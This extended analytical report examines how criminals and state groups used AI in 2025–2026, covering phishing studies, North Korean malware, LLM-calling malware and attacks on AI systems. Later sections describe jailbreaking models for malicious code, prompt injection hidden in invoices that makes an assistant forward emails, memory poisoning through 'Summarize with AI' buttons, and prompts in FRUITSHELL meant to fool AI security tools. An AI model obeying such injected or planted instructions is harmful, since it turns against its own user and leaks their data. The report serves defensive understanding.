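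A much larger experiment produced lower rates. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with a German university that regularly tests its staff with fake phishing emails. They started with 7,741 email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For most of these people, language models read the top five search results for the address, wrote a profile, chose a suitable fictitious sender and wrote an email. A senior researcher wrote tailored emails to another 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The remaining staff received a generic email written by AI or by a person.

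| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues calculated the 10.0% rate for the tailored AI emails from the number sent, but their other three rates from the number delivered.

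The researchers conclude that tailoring by AI almost triples the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because most recipients of the generic emails had no public information, and such people clicked less often in general. Among the roughly 600 recipients of generic emails who did have public information, about 7% clicked on the AI-written message and 5% on the human-written one. On this fairer comparison, tailoring raised the click rate by about half over the generic AI email and doubled it over the human one. These control groups were small, so the ratios are rough.

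The researcher's success fits an older result. As Czybik and colleagues summarise it, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that human-designed emails did better than GPT-4's, with click rates of up to 79% against 44%. But their own experiment used open models on local machines, without much effort to find the best one, and they intended the result as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. It therefore can't show whether a human expert would still beat the strongest models of late 2026.

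AI may be more useful to criminals than a human writer even if its emails are less persuasive. The researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, or about 29 minutes per click. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. A gang with one good writer might still have that person write to the finance director and use AI for everyone else.

More public information did not make people easier to deceive. About 6% of those with the richest profiles clicked on the tailored AI emails, compared with 12–13% of the others. The models reused less of the original wording when they had more material, and may have lost some useful details. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unsolicited invitations.

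Real attacks could have higher or lower click rates than this. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful. But it had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which criminals can't expect. Rates also vary a lot between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which generic AI-written emails had click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies.

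### More phishing in Microsoft's incident figures

If AI makes phishing cheaper and more persuasive, phishing should cause more break-ins. Microsoft's latest annual figures seem to fit. They compare two periods that each run from July to June, and Coker reports these shares of incidents by the way the attackers got in:

| Way in | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7% | 23% |
| Exploiting a public-facing application | 15% | 24% |
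| Other social engineering | 15% | 7% |

Coker calls the last category social engineering "overall", but it must cover ways of manipulating people other than phishing, because a category that included phishing could not be smaller than phishing alone. Coker also writes that AI is a "likely" reason the other two categories grew. The figures can't show this, because they record how attackers got in, not whether AI helped them.

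Phishing rose 16 percentage points, but phishing and other social engineering together rose only 8, from 22% to 30%. Part of phishing's apparent growth may therefore come from analysts classifying some borderline cases differently in the second year.

The figures also depend on which incidents are counted. Microsoft wrote in its 2025 annual report that 28% of the breaches its incident response team handled began with phishing or social engineering. Virtualization Review put social engineering's share at only 10% that year.

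A single software flaw can also change the shares greatly. In 2025, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint servers in a wave known as ToolShell. According to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026), at the wave's peak attackers got in through public-facing applications in 62% of the cases where the security company Cisco Talos could determine the starting point. That share fell to 18% in the first quarter of 2026, which Talos attributes partly to emergency patches. Phishing became the most common way in again, at over a third of cases. It could have regained first place just because SharePoint attacks had declined, without any improvement in the emails. The wave also fell within Microsoft's second period, so it may account for much of that period's rise in exploited applications.

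Microsoft says Tycoon2FA, a phishing service that criminals could rent, accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked each month at the service's peak. Tycoon2FA let customers get past multifactor authentication, the extra check that many accounts require besides a password. That makes a successful phishing email more valuable, whoever wrote it. Microsoft and its partners seized 330 of the service's web domains in March 2026. Phishing volume then fell from 2.7 billion emails in April to 2.4 billion in June, according to the Microsoft figures in KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026).

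AI may still have contributed to the rise in phishing incidents, since Czybik and colleagues found that tailored emails get more clicks and cost very little. To find out how much, Microsoft would need a reliable way to tell AI-written emails from human-written ones, and would then have to compare the break-ins that began with each.

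## Coral Sleet's malware and websites

Coral Sleet is Microsoft's main example of attackers who use AI to write malware and set up servers. It is one of the North Korean groups that pose as employers and send malware to people who apply. Jasper Sleet, which is also North Korean, has its workers apply for jobs instead.

Vlad H. has tracked Coral Sleet for about three years, at first under the name Storm-1877. He described the group on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast as financially motivated and opportunistic in choosing victims. Its methods used to change little, but in the six months or so before March 2026 it began trying one new form of attack after another on real targets, dropping those that failed and expanding those that worked. He attributes the change to the group's use of AI throughout its work.

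He saw the faster pace directly but inferred its cause, and there is at least one other possible explanation. Hutchins (2026), in *Inside Lazarus*, a study for the security company Expel, suggests that layoffs in the technology industry have hurt North Korea's fraudulent-worker scheme and pushed the country towards other ways of earning money. A malware group that had gained staff as a result would also try more things.

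### Malware in the coding test

Suppose the veterinary wholesaler's web developer is honest this time and is looking for a better-paid job. A recruiter from a cryptocurrency company contacts her, discusses her experience and sends her a coding test. She downloads the project and runs it to see what it does, which infects her computer.

On 11 March 2026, Microsoft (2026) described this kind of attack, known as Contagious Interview, in a separate post. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency traders or AI companies and imitate the whole hiring process, including technical discussions and follow-up messages. Sometimes the malware starts when the applicant runs a package that comes with the project. In newer attacks, it starts when the applicant opens the project in Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and clicks to trust its author. Other applicants reach a fake interview website,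 where they see a made-up technical error and instructions to fix it by pasting in a command.

The trick is well suited to programmers because employers often set them take-home tests, and running unfamiliar code is an ordinary part of their job. Hutchins adds that someone who has applied for hundreds of jobs without a reply may be less careful when an offer comes. If the wholesaler's developer does the test on her work laptop, the attackers may also get the company's source code and the passwords to its cloud services.

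Microsoft dates the campaign to at least December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the basic idea owes little to chatbots.

Microsoft has seen OtterCookie more often than any other malware in this campaign. Motoda, Koike and Hiyoshi (2025) named it in *OtterCookie, new malware used in Contagious Interview campaign*. Their team at NTT Security Japan had first noticed it in November 2024. OtterCookie is a backdoor, a program that lets attackers control a computer remotely, and is written in JavaScript, a language that many of the victims use every day. It runs the attackers' commands and looks for passwords, documents and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Cisco Talos traced its development through five versions.

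| Version | Seen by | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2024 | Runs commands sent by the attackers |
| 2 | November 2024 | Copies the clipboard, where people often paste passwords |
| 3 | February 2025 | Sends documents, images and cryptocurrency files |
| 4 | April 2025 | Checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine |
| 5 | August 2025 | Records keystrokes and takes screenshots |

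Microsoft has also tracked a variant since October 2025 that does much the same things but hides its code more thoroughly. OtterCookie went through five versions in a year, and Cisco Talos doesn't credit the attackers' use of AI for any of that development. The malware was already improving every few months before the acceleration that Vlad H. describes, so a new version isn't enough to show that AI sped up the work.

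### Many names for overlapping groups

Other companies have studied the same attacks, but it is hard to tell whether they are describing the same people. In *NICKEL ALLEY*, Sophos lists Storm-1877 and three other companies' names as equivalents for the group in the title, and treats Contagious Interview as the group's campaign. MITRE's *Contagious Interview* (2025) uses that name for the group itself. The Hacker News (2025) listed ten names for the activity, including Famous Chollima, DeceptiveDevelopment and WaterPlum. Microsoft's table gives no other company's name for Coral Sleet.

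Some of these lists also conflict. The *WageMole* entry in Malpedia, a malware catalogue, groups Storm-1877 with the North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities, but Microsoft tracks those workers mainly as Jasper Sleet.

Hutchins thinks several North Korean groups use their own variants of the same malware, and that researchers have tended to treat those groups as one. He therefore gave the group he had been watching its own name, HexagonalRodent. He is fairly confident that it is part of what the security company CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima, but he found no sign that HexagonalRodent also does fraudulent IT work.

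HexagonalRodent uses OtterCookie, fake coding tests and generative AI, so it may well be part of Coral Sleet or closely related to it, but nobody has shown that they are the same. Hutchins's evidence can make Microsoft's account more plausible, but can't confirm its details.

### Fake companies and disposable servers

Microsoft briefly describes how Coral Sleet uses AI coding tools to generate, refine and rewrite parts of its malware. The group also uses AI agents to help build fake company websites, set up remote servers, and quickly test and deploy payloads. Microsoft calls this "a fully AI-enabled workflow". The group has also jailbroken models to obtain malicious code that the models should have refused to write.

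Coral Sleet puts much of this on development platforms, online services that let programmers publish a website or test an application without running their own server. Attackers find them useful for the same reasons other users do. The platforms also have good reputations, so a company's filters are less likely to block a page hosted there than one on an obscure server.

Microsoft doesn't say how many websites the group built, which agents it used or how much time it saved. Hutchins gives more detail about HexagonalRodent. Some of its fake companies had whole leadership teams, and each member had a LinkedIn account and often an AI-generated portrait. One website, for a supposed company called AI Health Chains, had a video of laboratory workers as its background, and its files came from the servers of Anima, an AI website builder. Hutchins couldn't link the site to HexagonalRodent with certainty,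 but he found OtterCookie in coding tests from the company's GitHub account.

Building a front company used to take a lot of time, and a single suspicious applicant could expose it. If AI can build the website in an afternoon, the group loses less when the company is exposed. AI helps less with the other work of setting up a company. HexagonalRodent, for example, registered one in Mexico, which presumably required filing forms, paying fees and giving someone's name.

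A misconfigured server exposed the group's records, in which Hutchins counted 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets and 2,726 infected computers belonging to developers. The wallets recorded in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. This is an upper limit on the theft, because the records didn't include the private keys needed to spend the money, and many of the wallets had hardware protection. The records don't show how many of the infections depended on AI.

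According to Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack*, the group used Cursor, an AI code editor, to develop new loaders, small programs that fetch the main malware. Cursor told Hutchins that it had blocked the user. OpenAI said that a small number of linked accounts had asked ChatGPT about topics such as password recovery and server security, which also have legitimate uses. It called this "limited ChatGPT usage" and said it had found no novel capabilities in the exchanges.

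OpenAI has an interest in playing this down, and Expel sells protection against such attacks. But their accounts are compatible, because OpenAI was describing only its own service, and the group could have done most of its programming with other companies' models.

### Why quick replacement works

Many security products keep lists of known malware and malicious addresses. An analyst must first find a malicious file, and the security company then sends its customers a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes its fingerprint, so defenders also look for distinctive pieces of code. These survive small edits but not a thorough rewrite in another programming language or with a different structure.

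Lists of addresses have the same weakness. If defenders need three days to find and block a server, and the attackers replace their servers every two days, the list will contain only abandoned servers.

HexagonalRodent benefited from such a delay even without replacing everything. Hutchins found a few cases in which people had opened the infected tests on work computers with leading security products. The products raised alerts only much later, after their makers had added the addresses of the attackers' servers.

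AI is only one way to stay ahead of the lists, and perhaps not the most important. The attackers have long used Obfuscator.io, a tool that scrambles JavaScript to make it hard for people and scanners to read. Honest companies also use it to protect their products from copying. NVISO's *Contagious Interview Actors Now Utilize JSON Storage Services for Malware Delivery* (2025) describes how the attackers store malware on legitimate data-storage services, which doesn't require a language model either. An employer can't easily block these services because its own developers use them.

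Hutchins had expected AI to produce malware that was easy to catch, because language models learn from published examples and security companies already know the most widely published techniques. He now thinks he was partly wrong. The group mostly attacks individuals, whose computers often have little protection, so its malware doesn't need to be very good. He suspects that the corporate security products missed it because they don't monitor JavaScript and Python programs well, and because such programs look normal on a programmer's computer.

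Replacing malware quickly is less effective against defences that monitor what a program does. However often Coral Sleet rewrites OtterCookie, the new version still has to find the wallet files, read the clipboard and send the data somewhere. Microsoft advises defenders to look for this behaviour. But developers' own tools also search folders, start other programs and upload files, so a rule broad enough to catch every version would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

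### Look-alike domain names

Microsoft says some attackers use generative adversarial networks to create look-alike domain names automatically. These networks pair two models, a generator and a discriminator. The generator learns which words, lengths and combinations are common in a large collection of real domains, and adjusts its proposals according to the discriminator's judgements.

This could defeat a filter that looks for odd patterns, such as a long string of random letters. It may not be the best way to imitate a particular company, because an attacker who wants an address like the drug manufacturer's can change a letter or add a word such as "billing" without training two models. The network would be more useful to someone who wants thousands of plausible names and expects to lose most of them within days.

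The attacker still has to register each domain name, and a newly registered domain is suspicious even if its name looks natural. Microsoft doesn't name a group or campaign that used the method, or give an example of a domain produced this way. It mentions Coral Sleet in the same part of the post but links the group only to the use of development platforms.

### Signs that a model wrote the code

Microsoft found ticks, crosses and chatty comments, such as "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed", in the code of Coral Sleet's OtterCookie malware. Microsoft tells defenders to look for three further signs of AI-written code: long names that restate the obvious, needless layers of structure, and different names for related things.

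Hutchins points out that most people can't type an emoji quickly on a desktop keyboard, and that handwritten malware rarely has comments. When it does, they are short and full of slang. Malware with tick emojis and comments that explain each step in perfect English was therefore probably written with AI's help.

Microsoft was more cautious about very similar evidence in its 11 March post, five days after its main report. Its researchers found tutorial-style comments and emoji in FlexibleFerret, another backdoor from the Contagious Interview campaign. They wrote that such features "may indicate" the use of tools that speed up development, but mainly reflect the attackers' changing habits. The caption under the same code calls it AI-assisted without qualification.

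These signs also appear in honest programmers' code, and they don't always show that the attackers used AI, because the malicious coding tests often contain somebody else's work. Elastic Security Labs examined a test from May 2026 in which the attackers had copied a working online-shop template and added only small pieces of malicious code. If the template's author had used a chatbot, an analyst could find AI-written comments throughout the project even if the attackers hadn't used AI.

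Analysts can also add signs of AI use to the code they study. Cisco Talos used a language model to replace the scrambled names in OtterCookie with descriptive ones, which makes the code much easier to read. The descriptive names in the cleaned-up copy therefore come from the analysts' AI and aren't evidence that the attackers used AI.

The absence of signs of AI use is even less informative, because an attacker can delete the comments, tell the model not to write any, or remove them by scrambling the code. Hutchins found emoji and step-by-step explanations in an early loader for OtterCookie, but couldn't tell whether AI had helped write the original malware, partly because Obfuscator.io had removed the evidence.

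VoidLink, a set of hacking tools for Linux computers, shows that analysts can miss AI's role in writing malware. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) says the company's researchers first attributed it to an advanced, well-resourced team. They then found planning files on a server the developer had left open. One person had probably directed an AI agent to write nearly all of VoidLink. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) emphasises that the finished malware had not revealed the AI's involvement.

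VoidLink is also an exception to one of Microsoft's signs of AI use, inconsistent naming. Its developer had the AI write strict rules for naming and layout, and the code followed them closely. Inconsistent names may be a sign of careless AI use, which analysts would catch most often.

Neither Microsoft nor Hutchins gives an error rate for these clues. To calculate one, researchers would need to count how often each clue appears in malware known to be written by people and in malware known to be written by AI. Without those figures, the clues can support a judgement about one file but can't be used to estimate how much malware AI writes.

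Leaked prompts are much better evidence because they don't require anyone to recognize a chatbot's style, though they are available only when hackers are careless. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online, from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The prompts showed hackers using the models to write malware and look for software flaws.

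### What "one hundred percent" meant

Microsoft writes that AI usually assists malware developers, and that people still direct the writing from start to finish. When Vlad H. said "one hundred percent" on the podcast, he meant an emphatic yes, not an estimate that AI writes all malware.

The two statements are consistent if "authoring" means deciding what the code should do. Later in the conversation, Vlad H. describes someone "driving the AI" while it chooses the structure and writes the code.

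VoidLink shows how such a division of labour can work. In late November 2025 its developer gave an AI agent an outline and a small existing codebase, and had it draw up a plan. The plan included schedules, coding rules and tests for three imaginary teams of programmers, and covered up to 30 weeks of work. The agent then wrote the code stage by stage. By 4 December, about a week after the earliest plan, VoidLink worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. When Check Point Research gave the same documents to the same kind of tool, the model began producing code much like the original.

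The developer still had to decide what to build, check each stage and change the plan when something went wrong. It would be fair for Microsoft to call this human-guided and for Vlad H. to say that AI wrote it from beginning to end.

VoidLink has no reported connection with Coral Sleet, and OtterCookie is a poor example of malware written entirely by AI. Attackers were using OtterCookie well before the acceleration of late 2025, and Microsoft's sample may be an old program that they revised with AI. Two newer tools from HexagonalRodent are better examples. Hutchins concluded that AI had written them entirely, based on some of the prompts, which the attackers had accidentally leaked. He found both tools being tested in the wild while still in development. This supports the claim that such malware exists outside research, but not that it was already doing much damage.

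The post and the podcast differ on how much the operator needs to know. Microsoft says only that attackers no longer need deep expertise at every stage of development, while Vlad H. says they don't even need to know the basics of how malware is built. Check Point Research attributes VoidLink's quality to a developer who combined deep security knowledge with disciplined use of AI, which supports Microsoft's more modest claim. HexagonalRodent did well with much cruder tools, but against easier targets.

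Microsoft could have avoided most of this confusion by saying who wrote the code and who made the decisions. The term "operator-driven" sounds more reassuring than it should, because a person directing a model can still produce in a week what would once have taken a team months.

### When code loses its author's habits

Analysts often link a new attack to a known group by recognising its programmers' coding habits, which Vlad H. expects AI to remove. DeGrippo compared the effect to making the code anonymous. Vlad H. added that an agent could also vary how a group sets up its infrastructure, for example by registering 20 domains in 20 different ways, so that analysts could no longer recognise the group by its favourite suppliers.

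If that happens, defenders will have to investigate intrusions from scratch, without knowing who is behind them. When the wholesaler knows that an intrusion is Coral Sleet's, it can infer that the attackers probably want cryptocurrency and passwords, and it knows to ask its developers about recent job interviews.

The group's code was still recognisable in May 2026. That month a user called Maxwell offered programming work in Elastic's community Slack, a chat service, and sent the people who replied a coding test with malware hidden in pictures of national flags. No antivirus product flagged the infected projects that Elastic Security Labs collected, but its researchers linked them to Contagious Interview through similarities in the code, the malware's behaviour and the servers it contacted. The attackers had kept much of the old program, and many pieces of text in the code matched earlier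 OtterCookie samples.

They may have had no reason to rewrite the malware. Rewriting working software takes effort even with AI, and introduces new faults. A group that can already get past antivirus products may not care whether analysts recognise its malware afterwards, particularly if it works for a country already under heavy sanctions.

Some identifying marks also come from how a group is organised. Each OtterCookie sample that Hutchins linked to HexagonalRodent contained a team number and a code that probably identified the operator. The group used the same values in its records of the wallets each team had taken. Hutchins found six teams and 31 operator codes, and thinks managers used the system to track performance. An AI model could rewrite the rest of the malware, but managers would still want the codes so they could tell who had compromised each victim.

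AI can also mislead analysts about what kind of attacker they face. Before the leak, VoidLink's size and polish suggested to Check Point Research that a well-funded organisation was behind it. Analysts have often treated sophisticated malware as a sign of a state or a large criminal group, but that inference becomes much weaker if one capable person can produce the same thing in a week.

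## Malware that calls an AI model, and attacks on AI systems

Coral Sleet's developers use AI before an attack, but the program they send out is ordinary software. In its March report, Microsoft also describes two developments it considers early: malware that calls a language model while it runs, and attacks on companies' own AI systems.

Both are easily confused with attackers' everyday use of chatbots. If the gang that chose the veterinary wholesaler has a chatbot write its payload, the gang is using AI. If the payload, once on the finance manager's computer, sends a request to a model and carries out the instructions it gets back, the malware itself is using AI. If the gang hides a sentence in the fake invoice that makes the wholesaler's AI assistant forward the manager's emails, the gang is attacking an AI system, possibly without using AI itself. A single incident can involve more than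 one of these.

### Code that arrives after the malware

An ordinary malicious program contains all its instructions when it reaches the victim. A program that calls a model can instead contain a request in plain language, such as one asking for commands that copy the computer's documents. It usually also contains a key, a kind of password for using a model over the internet. The model sends back code, and the program runs it.

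A scanner that checks the file before it runs won't find the code for copying documents, because that code doesn't exist yet. The code may also differ between computers, so a fingerprint taken from one victim's machine may not match the code on another.

Malware's request to an AI model can also look harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described HONESTCUE in February. This malware asks Google's Gemini model for a short program that downloads and runs a file. Plenty of legitimate software does that, and Google thinks the prompt wouldn't look malicious to anyone who didn't know its context. HONESTCUE then runs the code in memory, which leaves no payload on the disk.

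Calling a model removes some fixed patterns from malware but creates new ones, because the original file still has to contain the request, the address of the model service and usually a key. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a Cisco Talos toolkit that looks for these traces in data about malware samples, without downloading or running the samples.

Microsoft says such malware is limited by reliability, latency and operational risk, but doesn't explain these limits. Reliability is a problem because a model can return a faulty command, and no operator is watching to correct it. Latency is a problem because the program has to wait for each reply, and it can't get one without a connection. Operational risk presumably includes the chance that an odd reply breaks something and alerts the victim, or that the model's provider keeps a record of the requests.

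Another weakness of this malware is that it depends on the AI provider. If the provider cancels a key, every copy that relies on that key loses its AI functions. Google says it has disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, two of the families that used Gemini.

### From PROMPTFLUX to CLOSEDQUORUM

Researchers have documented these families in the most detail. The dates show when they found or first reported each one.

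| Family | What it requests from a model | Kind of case | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX, June 2025 | New versions of its own code | Test | Could not yet compromise a victim |
| PROMPTSTEAL, June 2025 | Commands that collect documents and system details | Live attacks on Ukraine | Ran in real operations, with no published count of victims |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | Scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Academic prototype | Only in the laboratory |
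| HONESTCUE, September 2025 | Code that fetches and starts more malware | Probably a proof of concept | No reported victims |
| PROMPTSPY, February 2026 | Where to tap on a phone's screen | Offered on a website, but possibly a proof of concept | Unclear |
| CLOSEDQUORUM, September 2026 | A choice of next action | No confirmed attack | Nobody has reported a complete run |

PROMPTSTEAL is the best-supported case of malware calling an AI model during a live attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) attributes it to APT28, a Russian state group, and calls it the first malware Google had seen do this. The program poses as an image generator. While the victim types descriptions of pictures, it gets commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, through the hosting service Hugging Face. It runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

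The job is routine, and a competent programmer could have written the commands once and put them in the file. APT28 probably gained little except some variety in the code and some experience with the method.

PROMPTFLUX is closer to the self-rewriting malware that many people fear. One version has Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour. But in another version, the developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the old program with the new one, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found no ability to compromise a device or network. Google's summary still cites both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as evidence of a "new operational phase of AI abuse".

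The security company ESET (2025) found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Two days later, ESET learned that it was a research prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The NYU researchers had uploaded it during routine tests without clearly marking its origin, and it didn't work outside the laboratory, as iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports. ESET still calls it the first known case, which is accurate only if ransomware includes programs that no criminal has used.

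Unlike malware that relies on an outside provider, PromptLock calls gpt-oss:20b, an open model that attackers can host themselves, according to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*. No company can cut off access by canceling an API key, but the attackers still have to put the model somewhere. Downloading many gigabytes to the victim's computer would be conspicuous, and defenders can block a server that the attackers run as they would any other.

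PROMPTSPY, an Android program, makes the most sensible use of a model. It tries to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps so that the owner can't easily close it. Malware that taps fixed screen positions often fails at this because phones have different layouts. PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a description of the screen, taps the position Gemini returns, and repeats this until the app is pinned, according to Security Affairs' *PromptSpy abuses Gemini AI to gain persistent access on Android*.

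The number of people affected is less clear. Security Affairs describes a financially motivated campaign aimed mainly at users in Argentina, while Android Authority says the program may be a proof of concept. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the operators could replace the Gemini keys remotely, so cancelling one key would only interrupt them.

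CLOSEDQUORUM's developer dealt with the same weakness by using several providers. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the malware as a Windows program that queries up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) about what to do next, then takes the action with the most votes. It is meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets without further commands from a person. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) points out that it can keep running if it loses one of the services. The models also choose from a short list of actions, which is easier than writing working code, so the design may make the malware more reliable.

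Talos linked the developer to posts on criminal forums about payment-card fraud. The publicly distributed copy had placeholders instead of working keys, so Fetterman could work out from the code how the voting works but did not see the whole system run.

By late 2026, the designs had advanced much further than their known use, and Microsoft's description of these efforts as "experimental and uneven" still looked about right. The reliability problem is probably shrinking, because several of these programs called small or old models. PROMPTFLUX, for example, used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was far weaker than the models attackers could rent by the end of 2026. The published cases may also be unrepresentative, since researchers are more likely to find unfinished malware if its developers test it by uploading it to VirusTotal.

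Criminals have also used QUIETVAULT in real operations. It steals the login tokens that programmers use for GitHub and for NPM, a library of shared code. It then searches for more secrets using AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so it needs no key of its own. The victim may pay for the search through their subscription, and a provider would have trouble telling these requests from the programmer's own.

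### Instructions hidden in other people's text

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the two. Attackers exploit this by putting their own instructions in the material, a technique called prompt injection. If the finance manager's AI assistant summarises the fake invoice, it may also follow an instruction in white text that the manager can't see.

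Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but in the invoice example an outsider has made the assistant act against the manager, who has done nothing wrong. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only summarises can give a false summary, but one with access to email can send the company's files to a stranger.

Microsoft says it has observed prompt injection meant to alter a model's output or cause unintended actions, but it describes no incident and names no group. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives a more specific example, FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program for controlling a compromised computer. It contains prompts meant to get it past security products that use language models. Google has seen attackers use it, but doesn't report whether the prompts worked. Google lists FRUITSHELL among malware with new AI capabilities, although by its description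 the prompts target the defenders' AI rather than run a model for the attacker.

### Poisoning an assistant's memory

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferred format or the names of current projects. Memory poisoning means inserting a false fact or an unwanted instruction into those notes. The assistant may then treat it as the user's preference for weeks.

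Marketers were the first people Microsoft found doing this on any scale. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts of this kind in 60 days of email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products.

A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a visitor clicks it, their AI assistant opens with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made tools let website owners add these buttons without much technical knowledge, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to improve a site's visibility to AI.

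Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories, not how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its warning that readers' assistants "may already be compromised" could be true, but the count doesn't show it. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned recommendation is invented.

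A criminal could still use the same method with a more harmful instruction. Microsoft describes one plausible way this could happen without a dishonest company, in which an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also give too much weight to a malicious comment a stranger has left there.

Memory also lets an attacker plant instructions days before they cause harm. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical case in which a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions. The assistant changes its memory, and the attacker begins receiving updates to the user's schedule. An investigator would have to connect the leak with a document that the user may have forgotten. Microsoft based its account on reports from security researchers and didn't describe a criminal attack. In March it had said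 that the memory poisoning it observed was so far limited to marketing.

### The attacks on AI gateways in August 2026

By then, criminals had found that the ordinary software around the models was easier to attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state groups it tracked in 2025. It did see companies and researchers trying to copy Gemini's abilities by sending it huge numbers of prompts, more than 100,000 in one case.

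An AI gateway is a server that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. If the wholesaler uses three model providers, its ordering website, translation tool and customer chatbot can all send their requests through one gateway. The gateway stores the providers' keys and issues each application a substitute, called a virtual key, that works only on the gateway. This is easier to manage than putting the real keys in each application, but it means they are all kept in one place.

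Criminals had attacked LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, by another route in March 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a group called TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM and several other projects at their source, so organisations that installed the software also received a program that stole passwords and keys. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

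The later attacks were direct break-ins. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft post of 26 August, describes three compromised systems, only one of which was a gateway. It ran LiteLLM and was reachable from the internet, and the attackers probably got in through known flaws. They searched the running program for the model providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the login details of its database. They then used the login details to copy database records, including virtual keys and the settings for each model. They also installed software that mines cryptocurrency, removed rival criminals' miners and left themselves a way back in.

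The second system ran RAGFlow, which lets a model search a company's documents. The attackers altered the program to send them each provider key as someone entered it, so a company that became suspicious and replaced its keys might have handed over the new ones too. Microsoft found no mining software in this case.

The third ran Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. The attackers used it to run their own tasks, looked for passwords and keys in neighbouring programs, and installed a miner.

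All three count as attacks on AI systems because the victims were running AI software. None required deceiving a model, and most of the methods would have worked on other badly protected servers. Some of the attackers' code had the usual signs of being written by AI, but Microsoft drew no conclusion about who or what wrote it.

Microsoft doesn't report what the attackers did with the stolen keys. They could have sold them, since Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market where criminals resell access to AI services at the owners' expense. Malware that calls a model can also use stolen keys, as PROMPTSTEAL probably did, so a company that loses its keys could end up paying for someone else's attack.

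## What attackers do with AI after breaking in

The attackers who searched an AI gateway for keys in August 2026 were already inside their victim's systems. In the March report, Microsoft describes AI as an "on-demand research assistant" in the seven steps that follow a break-in, speeding up familiar work but adding little that is fundamentally new. Microsoft names no group or incident for these steps, but one earlier report and some later ones describe cases, including some in which AI did much more than research.

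### Questions to a chatbot

Microsoft lists ways attackers use AI after breaking in but describes no actual cases, so the examples here are invented. Suppose the gang that sent the veterinary wholesaler a fake invoice now controls the finance manager's computer.

To explore the network, one member of the gang copies a list of its machines into a chatbot. He doesn't understand the names, but the chatbot picks out one that probably belongs to the domain controller, the server that checks passwords on a Windows network. To move to another machine, a step called lateral movement, he lists the systems that the manager's account can reach. The chatbot suggests the file server because it holds far more data than any desktop computer.

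The gang also wants to keep its access after the manager restarts the computer, so it asks the model which ways of starting a program automatically would look ordinary on the computer's version of Windows. When the gang then gets an error opening the payroll folder on the file server, it pastes the message into the model and learns which permission is missing and what kind of account usually has it.

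To collect data, the gang asks the model for everything about what customers owe, and the model turns the request into a query for the accounting database. Copying the whole file server would take all night and might set off an alert, so the model goes through a list of the files and recommends taking the supplier contracts and leaving the product photographs. Finally, the model reads the wholesaler's accounts, suggests a ransom the company could afford and drafts the demand.

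At every step, someone has to give the model the material, read the answer and act on it, which limits how fast the attack can go. If each question takes five minutes, 20 questions take 100 minutes, and a gang member who misunderstands an answer may lose much more time. These questions are as hard for an AI company to refuse as requests for CVs, because network administrators ask much the same ones every day.

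### Seven minutes to the subscriber records

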